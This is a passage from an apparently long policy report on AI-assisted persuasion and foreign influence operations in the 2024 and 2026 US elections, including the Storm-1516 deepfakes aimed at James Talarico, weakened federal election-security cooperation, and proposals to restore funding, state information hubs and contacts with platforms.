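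The measured effects faded over time. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect in the Nature study remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

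An operation's effect has less time to fade if it starts a few days before the vote. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video can last up to a week. Repetition might also build up an effect that a single exposure doesn't have, but they concluded that testing this would take an unrealistically large number of participants.

No one knows exactly how much to discount laboratory results. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in their survey experiments would remain if the video ran as a YouTube ad. The median answer was 14 percent, and answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent.

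The researchers' cost estimates depend heavily on how much of the effect measured in a survey carries over to the real world. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional ads. But they assumed that the ad would keep only 1 percent of its survey effect and the chatbot would keep all of it. If the ad kept 14 percent, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. They chose 1 percent because persuasion often has minimal effects in the real world, and they acknowledged that they might be overstating the chatbot's effect. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that chatbots are already cheaper.

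### Were the fears about 2024 overblown?

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay think so. In Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, they argue that the predicted wave of AI manipulation in the 2024 elections did not come, and that other influences, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered much more. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mass persuasion is hard with any tool. Americans spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 election cycle, yet a review of field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on general-election choices at zero.
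2. People already have more content than they can read, so extra content has trouble finding an audience.
3. AI-driven targeting of individual voters has shown limited benefits, and campaigns have made limited use of it.
4. Party loyalty, social class and personal experience do more than online messages to determine how people vote.
5. People decide whom to trust, and they don't simply believe whatever they come across.

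*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, a December 2025 essay, supports the second point. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content does, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. An operation would therefore usually gain more from a bigger audience than from the better or cheaper writing that AI offers.

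One of several replies to Simon and Altay is that small effects can decide close races. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, but note that this can matter a great deal in a tight contest. This is true, but the operators would have to reach the right voters in the right place, and they can't be sure in advance which races will be that close.

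A second reply is that Simon and Altay's argument is mainly about national elections and is weakest for local contests, where voters often know little about the choices and few other messages compete. Lindsay notes that China has typically targeted down-ballot candidates who criticized its government. The Nature study also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, and they moved opinion by more than 10 points. The effect was much smaller for Harris and Trump, about whom most Americans had already made up their minds.

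Another fair objection is that the models have improved. The 2026 experiments used systems that did not exist during the 2024 campaign. In *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025), the Brennan Center answered "yes and no" to the question of whether the fears were overhyped. It agreed that AI had not transformed the 2024 elections, but expected attackers to rely on it more as they gained experience.

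Better models do little to solve the problem of reaching people, which was Simon and Altay's more important point. The exception is chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, sometimes about politics, so an operation that got its claims into the chatbots' answers would not need to recruit an audience. But it would have much less control over the conversation than the researchers had in these experiments.

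### From a million views to votes in one state

Suppose a foreign video about a Senate race gets 1 million views in the last week of the campaign, in a state where 3 million people vote. How many votes could it change?

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Total views | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of views from people who vote in the state | 10% | 50% |
| Views per person | 5 | 1 |
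| Voters reached | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Net share who switch to the favored candidate | 0.05% | 1% |
| Votes switched | 10 | 5,000 |
| Change in the margin, in votes | 20 | 10,000 |
| Change in the margin, in percentage points | 0.0007 | 0.33 |

The audience figures are assumptions. The low case is low because popular posts spread across state lines and a few heavy users often account for much of the viewing, as they did in 2016. In the high case, one in six of the state's voters sees the video, which would be a remarkable success for a foreign operation.

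The low rate of switching is Chen and colleagues' cautious figure for a real-world ad, which is 1 percent of the lasting 5-point effect in their survey. The high rate is the upper limit that Vargiu and Nai give for political advertising. Each switched vote changes the margin by two, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one. If the video only persuaded people to stay home, each lost vote would change the margin by one.

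Even the high case would reverse only a very close statewide race. But if the video kept 60 percent of the survey effect, the highest expert guess, 3 percent of viewers would switch and the margin would move by a full percentage point. That would make the video at least three times as effective as a typical political ad, which is hard to believe of a clip from an unknown account.

A smaller race would be easier to change. If 50,000 of the voters reached in the high case lived in one House district, the video would switch 500 votes there and move the margin by 1,000, enough to reverse only the closest House races.

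### Perception hacking

Perception hacking, which makes people doubt an election's procedures or result, can do harm without changing any votes. The losing side already has a reason to doubt the result, and domestic politicians may repeat the operators' claims.

Eady and colleagues found no sign that Russia's tweets changed votes in 2016, but they suggest that the largest effect of its social media campaign may have been mistrust of the election. Many Americans came to believe that Russia had affected the outcome, and some questioned whether Trump's presidency was legitimate. The researchers think this mistrust may in turn have made Americans readier to accept claims of voter fraud in 2020. They didn't test whether the campaign caused the mistrust or whether the mistrust affected how people responded to those claims. Mistrust of elections also has plenty of domestic causes, so the hypothesis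 is plausible but has little direct evidence.

If they are right, official warnings could do some of the same damage. When a government announces a foreign operation, voters learn that someone is tampering with what they see, and some may conclude that the vote itself is compromised. Simon and Altay similarly argue that alarmist talk about AI could reduce trust in democracy and satisfaction with it.

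The most relevant experiments concern chatbots and measured persuasion, not trust in elections. Telling people that AI wrote a message makes little difference to how persuasive they find it. Information about the source's motives seems to matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, and those who perceived it as politically biased were harder to persuade. Attributing a fake to Russia also gives people information about motive, so it might reduce the fake's persuasiveness more than an "AI-generated" label would. But voters who think officials are partisan may, for the same reason, discount the government's warning.

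A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show a fake ballot video to four randomly chosen groups. One group would see nothing else, one would also get a correction from the county, one a federal statement naming who was behind the video, and one a general warning about foreign meddling. The researchers would then ask everyone whether they thought the video was real and how much they trusted the count. Both questions are necessary because a warning could help people recognize the video as fake but also reduce their trust in the count.

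No one has run such a test yet, but there are reasons to prefer specific warnings. In 2024, federal officials identified the Pennsylvania ballot video as fake and said who had made it, so voters knew what to disregard. In his July 2026 address, President Trump made sweeping claims about foreign interference without evidence of altered votes, which gave people a reason to distrust elections in general without telling them what specific content to ignore. Democrats who said that Russia had put Trump in office in 2016 created a similar problem.

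Officials also have to consider how many people have seen the fake. If a video has 300 views, a national press conference will introduce it to millions of people, some of whom won't believe the correction. A private warning to the county and the platform avoids that risk and still lets the county prepare an answer in case the video spreads.

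## What happened in the 2026 midterms, and did weaker cooperation make a difference?

Russia ran several influence operations against Democratic candidates before the midterms, and China and Iran seem to have done less. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and no public evidence shows that a foreign government interfered with voting or counting. Election offices lost contacts and information because cooperation weakened. Weaker cooperation may also explain why no federal agency publicly attributed the fake videos that spread during the Texas Senate race in October, but nobody has shown that weaker cooperation changed any votes.

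### Russian networks

The Russian network Matryoshka, also known as Operation Overload, floods social media with fake news reports. Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* describes videos from September 10 to 14 that accused at least nine Democratic politicians of corruption, antisemitism or other misconduct. Other posts claimed that Democrats planned to falsely blame Russia for meddling in the midterms, a claim that could make viewers less likely to believe later warnings about Russian interference. Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, attributed the material with high confidence to Matryoshka and a foundation started by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also founded the Internet Research Agency.

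Some of the videos used celebrities. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warned of deepfakes in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urged people not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). But Graphika found that some clips, including footage of Roberts, were authentic recordings with false text laid over them, which requires no AI.

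Matryoshka's view counts are misleading. Bloomberg analyzed 130 videos and fake newspaper pages that the network published between September 10 and October 9. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*, a Ukrainian summary of the findings, reports that posts could gain 200,000 views in their first hour and then stop gaining them. One video about Senator Amy Klobuchar had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts. Real audiences don't behave like that, so most of the views probably came from bots. X suspended 80 percent of the accounts Bloomberg had linked to the campaign, and removed ten more after Bloomberg contacted the company.

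Storm-1516, the network behind the 2024 Pennsylvania ballot video, is better at reaching real people. It stages videos, often with actors, and spreads them through influencers with large followings. By the end of March 2026, Bloomberg had identified more than 190 of its fabricated stories, which had hundreds of millions of views in total, according to iPress' *Storm-1516 перетворила російську дезінформацію на конвеєр*, another Ukrainian summary. One of the most active spreaders had 633,000 followers on X. X suspended that account in March, a few days after Bloomberg asked about it, and restored it a week later.

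A third operation, Doppelgänger, spread posts suggesting that Democrats had turned away from Israel. According to Steinfeld's *Welche Rolle spielen Desinformationen vor den US-Midterms?*, a report for the German broadcaster ZDF, the threat intelligence company Alethea attributes the operation to the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under US and EU sanctions. US officials confirmed to the New York Times that Doppelgänger was active before the midterms, so at least part of the government was still tracking these networks.

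### China, Iran and unattributed networks

Senator Mark Warner said Chinese operations were more selective than Russia's and aimed at local races, according to CBS News. Representative Jim Himes said there was "no reason to believe" that China had given up the highly targeted efforts of past elections, The Straits Times reported. Himes was inferring this from China's past behavior rather than reporting a finding about 2026.

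There is also some public evidence. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reported three days before the vote that Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese campaign, was active again. *X Suspends 13,000 Accounts In Suspected China-Russia-Iran Operations Targeting US Politics* (Zhang, 2026) reported that X had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts in August, but that only about 200 posted content that could manipulate American debates, about AI data centers and energy policy. Zhang writes for the Epoch Times, which is strongly hostile to the Chinese government and so has little reason to understate the problem.

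Iran's role is less clear. X included Iran among the countries it linked to fake accounts, but Warner said Iranian actors were "looking at disruption in Europe". The best-documented Iranian message about the result was an AI-generated video that Iran's embassy in India posted openly after the vote. It showed President Trump fainting and Secret Service agents throwing him into a bin. Many users thought the fainting was real, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran's AI-generated video of Trump fainting after midterms loss* (2026).

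Iran may have affected the election more through its war with the United States than through anything it posted online. Hindustan Times cites a Reuters report that Iran was prolonging the conflict to weaken Trump before the midterms. It also cites surveys in which voters' main complaint was inflation, which the war had worsened. Prolonging a war to hurt a president is hostile foreign policy rather than an influence operation in the usual sense.

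Cyabra, a social media monitoring company, also found inauthentic networks whose origin it did not determine. It studied roughly 274,000 posts about six races and estimated that one in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity, but real users still accounted for 99.8 percent of views on X, according to UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026).

Researchers at McGill University found 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used deepfakes of Canadian influencers, and some of the videos were about the midterms. They concluded only that someone outside North America ran the network, according to Head Topics' *McGill study finds 293 deepfake accounts viewed 20 million times*. Federal intelligence could help most in cases like this, where private researchers have found the accounts but not who runs them.

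### What X removed

On October 14, X announced that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts in three suspected operations linked to China, Russia and Iran. Its Global Government Affairs team said the accounts had posted about candidates and public figures across the political spectrum (Khaama Press, *X Suspends More Than 13,000 Accounts*, 2026).

X did not say how many accounts it linked to each country, and VOA's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to China, Russia and Iran* notes that the company published no evidence for its findings. Outside researchers therefore couldn't check the attributions or look for the same operators on other platforms.

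X credited its own monitoring and investigations, which suggests that it could find such networks without federal help, though it may have received a tip it didn't mention. The total is also a poor measure of influence, since one account with 633,000 followers matters more than thousands of bots that nobody reads.

### The October intelligence briefing

Warner and Himes spoke to reporters on October 21 about the classified report they had just received. They could not give details, but Politico learned more, and UA.News' *U.S. intelligence has uncovered a covert Russian campaign* summarizes what it found. The intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia wanted to weaken candidates of either party who supported Ukraine, and to make Americans distrust their government and voting machines. Russia was using AI to produce content faster and reach more people.

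The agencies had found no Russian attempts to hack election infrastructure or campaign networks. CBS News reports that recent assessments also showed no foreign effort to manipulate voting machines or vote counts. Himes added that a "grab bag" of other actors, including North Korea, was considering what to do.

Republican lawmakers objected that the Democrats were reporting the intelligence selectively and saying too much about Russia and too little about China. The objection had some merit in the case of Warner's remark that Russia was "going after Democrats", because the report named no candidates. When Warner mentioned James Talarico of Texas and Jon Ossoff of Georgia, he was citing news coverage.

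But Himes told reporters the same day that Russia was targeting supporters of Ukraine in both parties. The report focused most on Russia because of the scale of its campaign. Every politician on Graphika's September list was a Democrat. Outsiders would have to read the classified text to judge whether the Democrats played down China.

Earlier reports might have reduced this argument by giving both parties the same material months before the vote. Besides the reports due in the last 120 days, ODNI had missed a May 7 deadline for one on election vulnerabilities and foreign intelligence threats, according to a letter from Himes and three other Democrats that Shorman describes. The House committee planned a closed bipartisan briefing for the last week of October, by which time many people had voted.

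### The fake videos about James Talarico

On Tuesday, October 20, an account on X posted two videos in which a man falsely accused Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexually assaulting him when he was a pupil. Early voting in the state had opened the day before, as YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) notes. Talarico had taught at the school, and the man in the videos used the name of a real former pupil.

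KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), an NPR story, explains how the accusation spread. The account that posted it was about a month old and had few followers. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill of Clemson University flagged as bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos in new posts. All three had previously amplified stories that researchers attributed to Storm-1516, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. Other accounts then reshared their posts in replies to politicians and journalists. Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views of one video within 24 hours.

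On Wednesday the fact-checking site Lead Stories telephoned the real former pupil, who said that he was not the man in the videos and that Talarico had never abused him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). He thought somebody had taken pictures from his Facebook page to make what he called "very bad AI". Lead Stories also used detection software, which rated both videos as more than 99 percent likely to be AI-generated, but his denial is better evidence because such software can't be used to check whether an accusation is true.

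Graphika attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence the same day. Clemson's researchers and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, agreed. They relied on how the videos looked and who spread them. The Associated Press story *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (Swenson, 2026) reports Linvill's finding that accounts sharing the new material had shared the network's earlier fakes. This is good evidence about which network made the videos, but it doesn't show who in Russia ordered them.

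By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had taken down their posts. On October 27, the Associated Press still found copies online with hundreds of shares. Meduza reports that one post drew more than 1.3 million views.

Experts differed slightly on how the operators had used AI. Linvill said Storm-1516 typically films real actors and swaps their faces, while Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, thought AI had probably generated the Talarico video. Either method would have let the operators attribute their accusation to a real person whose link to Talarico anyone could confirm. Another video from the same campaign season, made to look like a newscast, used a former intern's name and photograph to attack Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. Farid called that video a "fairly low-tech fake."

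No federal agency seems to have publicly attributed the Talarico videos before the vote. CISA, which had identified some videos as Russian in earlier elections, did not respond to the Associated Press. The FBI (2026) had published three election notices on October 15, covering threats to election workers, election crimes and scams. The Justice Department told the Epoch Times that day that it would use "every available tool" against foreign influence, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Agencies could still have warned X or Talarico's campaign privately.

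### How this compares with 2024

| | Pennsylvania ballot video, 2024 | Talarico videos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First post | October 24, about 3 p.m. Eastern | October 20 |
| Who showed it was false | The county board of elections, within three hours | The real former pupil, through Lead Stories, the next day |
| Researchers' attribution | The same day | The next day |
| Federal attribution | A little more than a day after the post | None known before the vote |
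| Spread after the correction | Still circulated widely | Copies still online a week later |

The main difference is that federal officials issued a statement in 2024 but not in 2026. The cuts may not be the reason, because the cases also differ in other ways. The 2024 video was about ballots, so a county office could compare the ones shown with real ones, and CISA had an obvious reason to get involved. The 2026 videos made a personal accusation that no election office could check. Federal officials may also have been more willing to step into a presidential race than a Senate one.

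A closer match is a 2024 video in which Storm-1516 made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. An ODNI official told reporters within about a week that Russians were behind it. Agencies had publicly attributed a smear against a candidate before, so the subject alone doesn't explain their silence in 2026.

But the Walz case is also a reason not to give federal statements too much credit. Mother Jones' *Putin is meddling in the midterms to help Trump* (2026) reports that tens of millions of Americans saw the accusation against Walz. Mother Jones is a left-leaning magazine, and the article promotes its author's book. If the figure is roughly right, though, the Walz smear reached many more people than the Talarico videos did. Talarico's race was also smaller, and fact-checkers and researchers already knew the technique.

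Two or three cases are too few to separate the effect of the cuts from all these differences, and journalists probably cover the most dramatic ones. A better test would be to take every Russian fake that passed, say, 100,000 genuine views in each election and measure how long it took to debunk, attribute and remove each one. Longer delays in 2026 than in 2024, for similar fakes on similar platforms, would be much stronger evidence that the cuts mattered.

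### Election Day and its aftermath

Voting on November 3 went ahead without widespread disruption, according to NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026). Officials dealt with flooding, late openings and broken equipment. *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described few serious threats and many unfounded accusations that day.

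Most of the bomb threats targeted schools in northwest Ohio. In Toledo, police evacuated about 40 people who were voting or waiting to vote at an elementary school, some still holding their ballots. Voting later resumed. Authorities described the threats as swatting, or false reports meant to draw armed police, according to enikos.gr's *Απειλές για βόμβες σε σχολεία του Οχάιο*. Early reports did not identify the callers, and so far there is no evidence that a foreign government was involved.

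Another scare had a domestic suspect. Federal authorities charged an Oklahoma City man with mailing hundreds of letters containing white powder to public officials before the 2024 and 2026 elections, according to PBS News' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026).

In Fulton County, Georgia, some voters got text messages falsely claiming that their polling places had moved. The county warned people on social media and referred them to the state's website. It did not say who had sent the messages or how many people had received them, according to UA.News' *Americans Are Receiving Fake Messages About Changes to Polling Places* (2026).

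The FBI did publicly correct one rumor, which claimed that it had raided a warehouse in Houston and found 20,000 counterfeit ballots marked for Democrats. The FBI's Houston office said this was false and that it had carried out no election-related operation. UA.News' *FBI Debunks False Claim of 20,000 Stolen Ballots in Texas* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report, traces the story to a Trump supporter with fewer than 3,000 followers, whose post got more than 400,000 views.

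The FBI's reply shows that federal officials could still respond to a rumor on Election Day. But this rumor was about the bureau's own agents, so answering it required no intelligence and no attribution to a foreign government. The reply was also unusual, since the administration mostly stayed out of such matters that day.

Local politicians handled a similar problem in Westchester County, New York, where a fault in ballot scanners led some right-wing commentators to claim fraud. Both candidates in the affected House race told voters not to be deterred, and the Republican, Mike Lawler, promised that "every ballot will be counted." Skeptical Republicans may well have found that more convincing than a statement from CISA.

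Warner and Himes had asked the heads of ODNI and the CIA to be reachable by phone on Election Day in case Trump blamed a defeat on foreign interference. That night, as it became clear that Republicans would lose both chambers, Trump told the New York Times he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results.

### Contacts and resources

The claim by DiMolfetta's sources that federal cooperation had weakened is well supported if it refers to resources and contacts. CISA's staff losses, the missing briefings and the closed offices are all documented. The day before the vote, the New York Times reported that CISA would be "largely absent" on Election Day, as quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

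The administration can point to some resources that it shifted toward protecting the election. In a September order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called protecting the midterms a "must-succeed" mission, according to UA.News' *Pentagon receives intelligence to protect the facility from foreign supplies* (2026), a summary of a Fox News report. The Pentagon refused to explain how it was carrying out the order, so outsiders can't tell how much changed. Even a large effort to collect intelligence would not have restored the contacts through which county clerks used to receive it.

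Shorman reports that the losses mattered less in some of the largest jurisdictions. Monica Gordon, the clerk of Cook County, Illinois, praised her technology team but worried about smaller counties.

### The speed and reach of warnings

It is less clear whether Americans got slower or weaker warnings as a result. In the Talarico case, private researchers attributed the videos within about a day, and national news outlets reported their findings. A federal statement might have gotten more attention, but it might not have been faster, since the old process took about a week on average.

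The best chance to limit the spread was probably in the first 12 hours, when only a small account and some bots had shared the videos. A tip to X could have helped then if federal analysts already knew about the account. But X could have acted without a tip, because the three large accounts had spread Storm-1516's stories before. Only federal records could show whether the government had anything useful to pass on.

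Election offices probably lost more than the public did. Jennifer Morrell runs The Elections Group, a nonpartisan organization that trains election officials. She said states and counties had done a great job of finding money to replace some services, but had lost "the ability to be quickly alerted" to intelligence on foreign threats. Nobody has publicly identified a warning that failed to reach an office in 2026, though an office might never learn it had missed one.

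Himes worried that the government had lost technical experts and might no longer detect some threats. If he is right, the lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would have been in 2024. Still, private companies, states and platforms were also looking, and a large attack on voting systems would have been hard to hide from all of them.

### Harm to voters

There is no good evidence that weaker cooperation harmed voters. Talarico beat his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, according to a headline that ran alongside The News International's *2026 US midterms likely to reshape cybersecurity, AI policy* (2026). The videos could still have reduced his margin.

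A rough calculation suggests that any effect was small. Suppose half of the 1.3 million views came from different Texas voters and 1 percent of them switched to Paxton, the same generous assumptions as in the earlier example of a Senate race. Those 6,500 voters would change the margin by 13,000 votes. About 8 million Texans voted in the 2022 midterms, so at similar turnout that would be roughly 0.16 percentage points. If only a tenth of the views came from Texas voters, each voter watched five times, and 0.05 percent switched, the video would have changed 13 votes. An accusation of a serious crime might persuade more people than an ordinary ad, but many viewers would have heard that the video was fake.

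The Russian videos also competed for attention with a lot of AI-generated American material. In March the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released an ad with an AI-generated Talarico speaking to the camera, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). By October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026).

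If foreign operations rarely change many votes, the result would probably have looked much the same with or without the closed offices, so a calm election is poor evidence of whether they were needed. The offices were also meant to protect trust in elections, and no published study has measured whether the 2026 fakes damaged it.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Many of the people who know most about the lost cooperation have a stake in how others see it. Warner and Himes stood to become committee chairmen if Democrats won. Morrell had been a CISA contractor. Officials who spoke anonymously may have wanted to defend their old programs, and readers can't check what jobs they held. Graphika, Alethea and Cyabra sell services that detect influence operations, so they benefit when people take the threat seriously.

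These witnesses are more convincing when they admit things that don't help their case. Himes had a political interest in alarming people about foreign threats, but he repeatedly said there was no sign of an attempt to interfere with the voting. Morrell criticized the cuts but praised how states had coped. Cyabra acknowledged that real users accounted for nearly all views on X. Their accounts are therefore good evidence that contacts were lost and that foreign operations were active, but they give little reason to think those operations did great damage.

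### The 45-day assessment

An official assessment due by December 18 could settle some of this. Executive Order 13848, which Trump signed in September 2018, requires the Director of National Intelligence to assess foreign interference within 45 days of a federal election. The order's definition of interference includes covert attempts to influence voters or undermine confidence in the result, so the assessment would have to cover operations like Storm-1516's.

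The requirement depends on a national emergency that lapses each September unless the president renews it, as Trump and Biden both did in earlier years. If Trump renewed it again in September 2026, the deadline still applies, but ODNI has to deliver the assessment only to the president and senior officials. The public didn't see the assessment of the 2022 midterms until December 2023.

Even a published assessment would probably not estimate how many votes the operations changed. In their report on the 2020 election, the intelligence agencies declined to judge the effect of foreign activity on the outcome. But an assessment could show whether the government had identified who made the Talarico videos, and perhaps when it did so.

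## What would rebuild the defenses, and who proposes it?

Most American proposals would restore money and staff, which Congress can do fairly quickly if the president cooperates. Trust and contact with technology companies are harder to restore by law. France, Sweden and Canada have each tried a different way to counter foreign operations through public warnings without policing their citizens' speech.

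### Money and staff

Congress had already approved some of the money in a spending law of April 30, 2026, which provided $39.6 million for CISA's election work, including an election adviser in each of the agency's regions and the EI-ISAC. Padilla and Morelle wrote in the letter they released on September 3 that the EI-ISAC had received none of this money. They asked for a reply by September 9. Homeland Security and CISA did not immediately respond to questions about the letter, according to NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026).

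The lawmakers had limited legal leverage because Congress had put these instructions in a statement accompanying the law, which agencies usually follow but courts generally don't enforce. Congress could name the EI-ISAC and the amount in the text of the next law, but President Trump could veto it, or his budget office could release the money slowly. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) warns that enactment alone doesn't guarantee access to funds. A president can't lawfully cancel spending without Congress, but money available for only one year can expire before a court rules.

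The administration wants to cut these defenses further. Its budget requests for 2026 and 2027 would have ended CISA's dedicated election work, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. The 2027 request would also cut $385 million and about 867 positions from the agency (MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*). House Republicans' bill would give CISA $2.4 billion, which Democrats call a $250 million cut (CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*). Temporary funding runs out on December 11.

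State technology officials would rather have money they can spend themselves. Their association, NASCIO, made restoring the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program its top request to Congress (Quinlan, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*, 2026). The program provided $1 billion over four years. The House voted in November 2025 to renew it through 2033, but the bill contains no money, according to StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants* (2025). In June 2026, state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million a year, with at least 80 percent going to local services (SC Media, *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants*, 2026).

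Eighty percent of $300 million is $240 million, or about $77,000 for each of the country's roughly 3,100 counties if no town, school district or water system got a share. That would buy some basic protection for an office like Lincoln County's, but it would not reveal who made a fake video.

The fear of censorship hardly applies to grants or security scans. Distrust is a bigger problem for CISA's own services than for grants, because a state can spend a grant on a private tester and keep the results to itself. But Homeland Security runs the grant program, and Secretary Markwayne Mullin had already vowed to withhold federal money from states that rejected the administration's election changes. Congress would need to write the grant conditions into law and bar the department from adding its own.

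### What the new Congress has announced

Representative Bennie Thompson, who is in line to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, wants to speed up hiring at CISA and extend the grants. Senator Maggie Hassan, his likely counterpart in the Senate, wants to reverse the cuts to the agency. Both shared their plans with Starks, who reported them in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they don't have enough votes to override a veto on their own.

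Congressional Democrats can investigate without the president's signature. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) predicts many more subpoenas than major laws. Thompson has told Mullin to preserve his department's documents, and Senator Richard Blumenthal has set a January 4 deadline for records he requested earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Empowered congressional Democrats gear up for battles over immigration and ICE oversight* (2026). CISA's unpublished 2025 review of its election work would be especially useful, as would any log of warnings that federal agencies considered but didn't send. The administration could contest the subpoenas in court for months.

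The Senate can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees. At his November 19 hearing, Michael LoSapio, Trump's choice to lead CISA, would not commit to seeking more money or staff. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned to hold up his confirmation after he declined to call the January 6 riot an attack (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). But blocking him would not give states a director they trust, because the president can leave an acting one in place, and CISA has already gone nearly two years without a confirmed director.

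### Rebuilding trust with the states

In a June letter to Mullin, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee linked the new money to trust. They asked how CISA would make sure its new advisers were nonpartisan, and asked him to confirm that immigration officers would stay away from polling places. These requests are sensible, but a promise from the department would do little to reassure officials who already distrust it.

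When hackers defaced Arizona's candidate website in 2025, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes delayed telling CISA. His office had "lost confidence" in the agency's ability to cooperate in good faith, according to Norden, and more staff at CISA would not have changed the decision to delay.

Congress also has to decide whether to renew the 2015 law that protects shared threat information from public disclosure. The law expires on December 11. Banks, utilities and other industries want its liability protections extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*), but Senator Rand Paul has obstructed this. Renewal would do little to address states' newer worry that the White House itself will publish their security details.

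A law could address that worry more directly by forbidding federal agencies to publish an election office's test results, or give them to prosecutors, without the office's consent. Because the law would limit the government's power, it is less open to the first objection, that officials will misuse that power. But Trump would have to sign the law and his administration would have to obey it, and some states would probably wait for a different president before sharing anything.

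### A hub that Washington doesn't run

States could avoid much of this problem by sharing information through a body outside federal control. Norden recommends networks between states and working groups within each state, like those in Montana, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Galicia suggests expanding the Ohio Cyber Reserve, which trains local governments and responds to cyberattacks, so that it can also detect deepfakes and influence campaigns. She wants federal backing for such units because state efforts could otherwise remain fragmented.

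The EI-ISAC is the closest thing to a national nonprofit hub. When CISA cut its funding in 2025, a spokesperson said nothing prevented the Center for Internet Security from paying for it with other money, according to Spotlight PA's *‘Serious consequences’* (2025). States could arguably pay too. The $10 million a year that CISA first cut from the two sharing centers comes to $200,000 per state, less than Minnesota expected to spend on penetration tests. Replacing all of the centers' federal support would cost more, and some states would decline to pay.

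A hub with good contacts in many offices can do a lot without secret intelligence. In 2024, when election offices received envelopes containing white powder, CISA's advisers circulated a photograph of one within hours so that other offices and postal inspectors could intercept the rest. Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania gave this example in a letter defending the agency.

But the hub would lack the government's intercepts, informants and subpoenas, and Norden acknowledges that no state or private group can replicate federal intelligence on foreign threats. The hub might recognize a coordinated campaign by a new group without knowing whether a government was behind it, or which one.

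One compromise would be a one-way feed, in which federal agencies send declassified warnings to the hub but never see what its members report. States would give up nothing, but analysts would lose the reports that used to improve their warnings, and the president could stop the feed at any time. Some local governments might also object to the hub itself. Lincoln County unplugged its sensor because it distrusted the nonprofit, not the federal government. State officials could also misuse a hub against domestic critics, so its rules should confine it to security threats and evidence of foreign origin.

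### Restoring contact with companies

Thompson wants CISA to rebuild its coordination with the industries that run critical infrastructure, after the administration ended the advisory council they had used. That would help defend against hacking, but it would not obviously replace the FBI's tips to social networks about fake accounts.

Reopening a small FBI team under the 2024 rules for contact with platforms would be the simplest way to bring those tips back. To guard against misuse, the FBI could publish how many tips it sent and how many accounts companies removed, and let an inspector general check whether any of those accounts belonged to Americans. States' distrust matters less because the team would not need access to state systems. Companies might still worry about angering the White House.

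An attorney general could reopen the team with a memo, but a successor could close it the same way. Congress could require the team by law, but a legal mandate did not protect the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The team would be harder to weaken if the law also gave it its own budget and specific duties and required regular public reports.

### Labels on AI content

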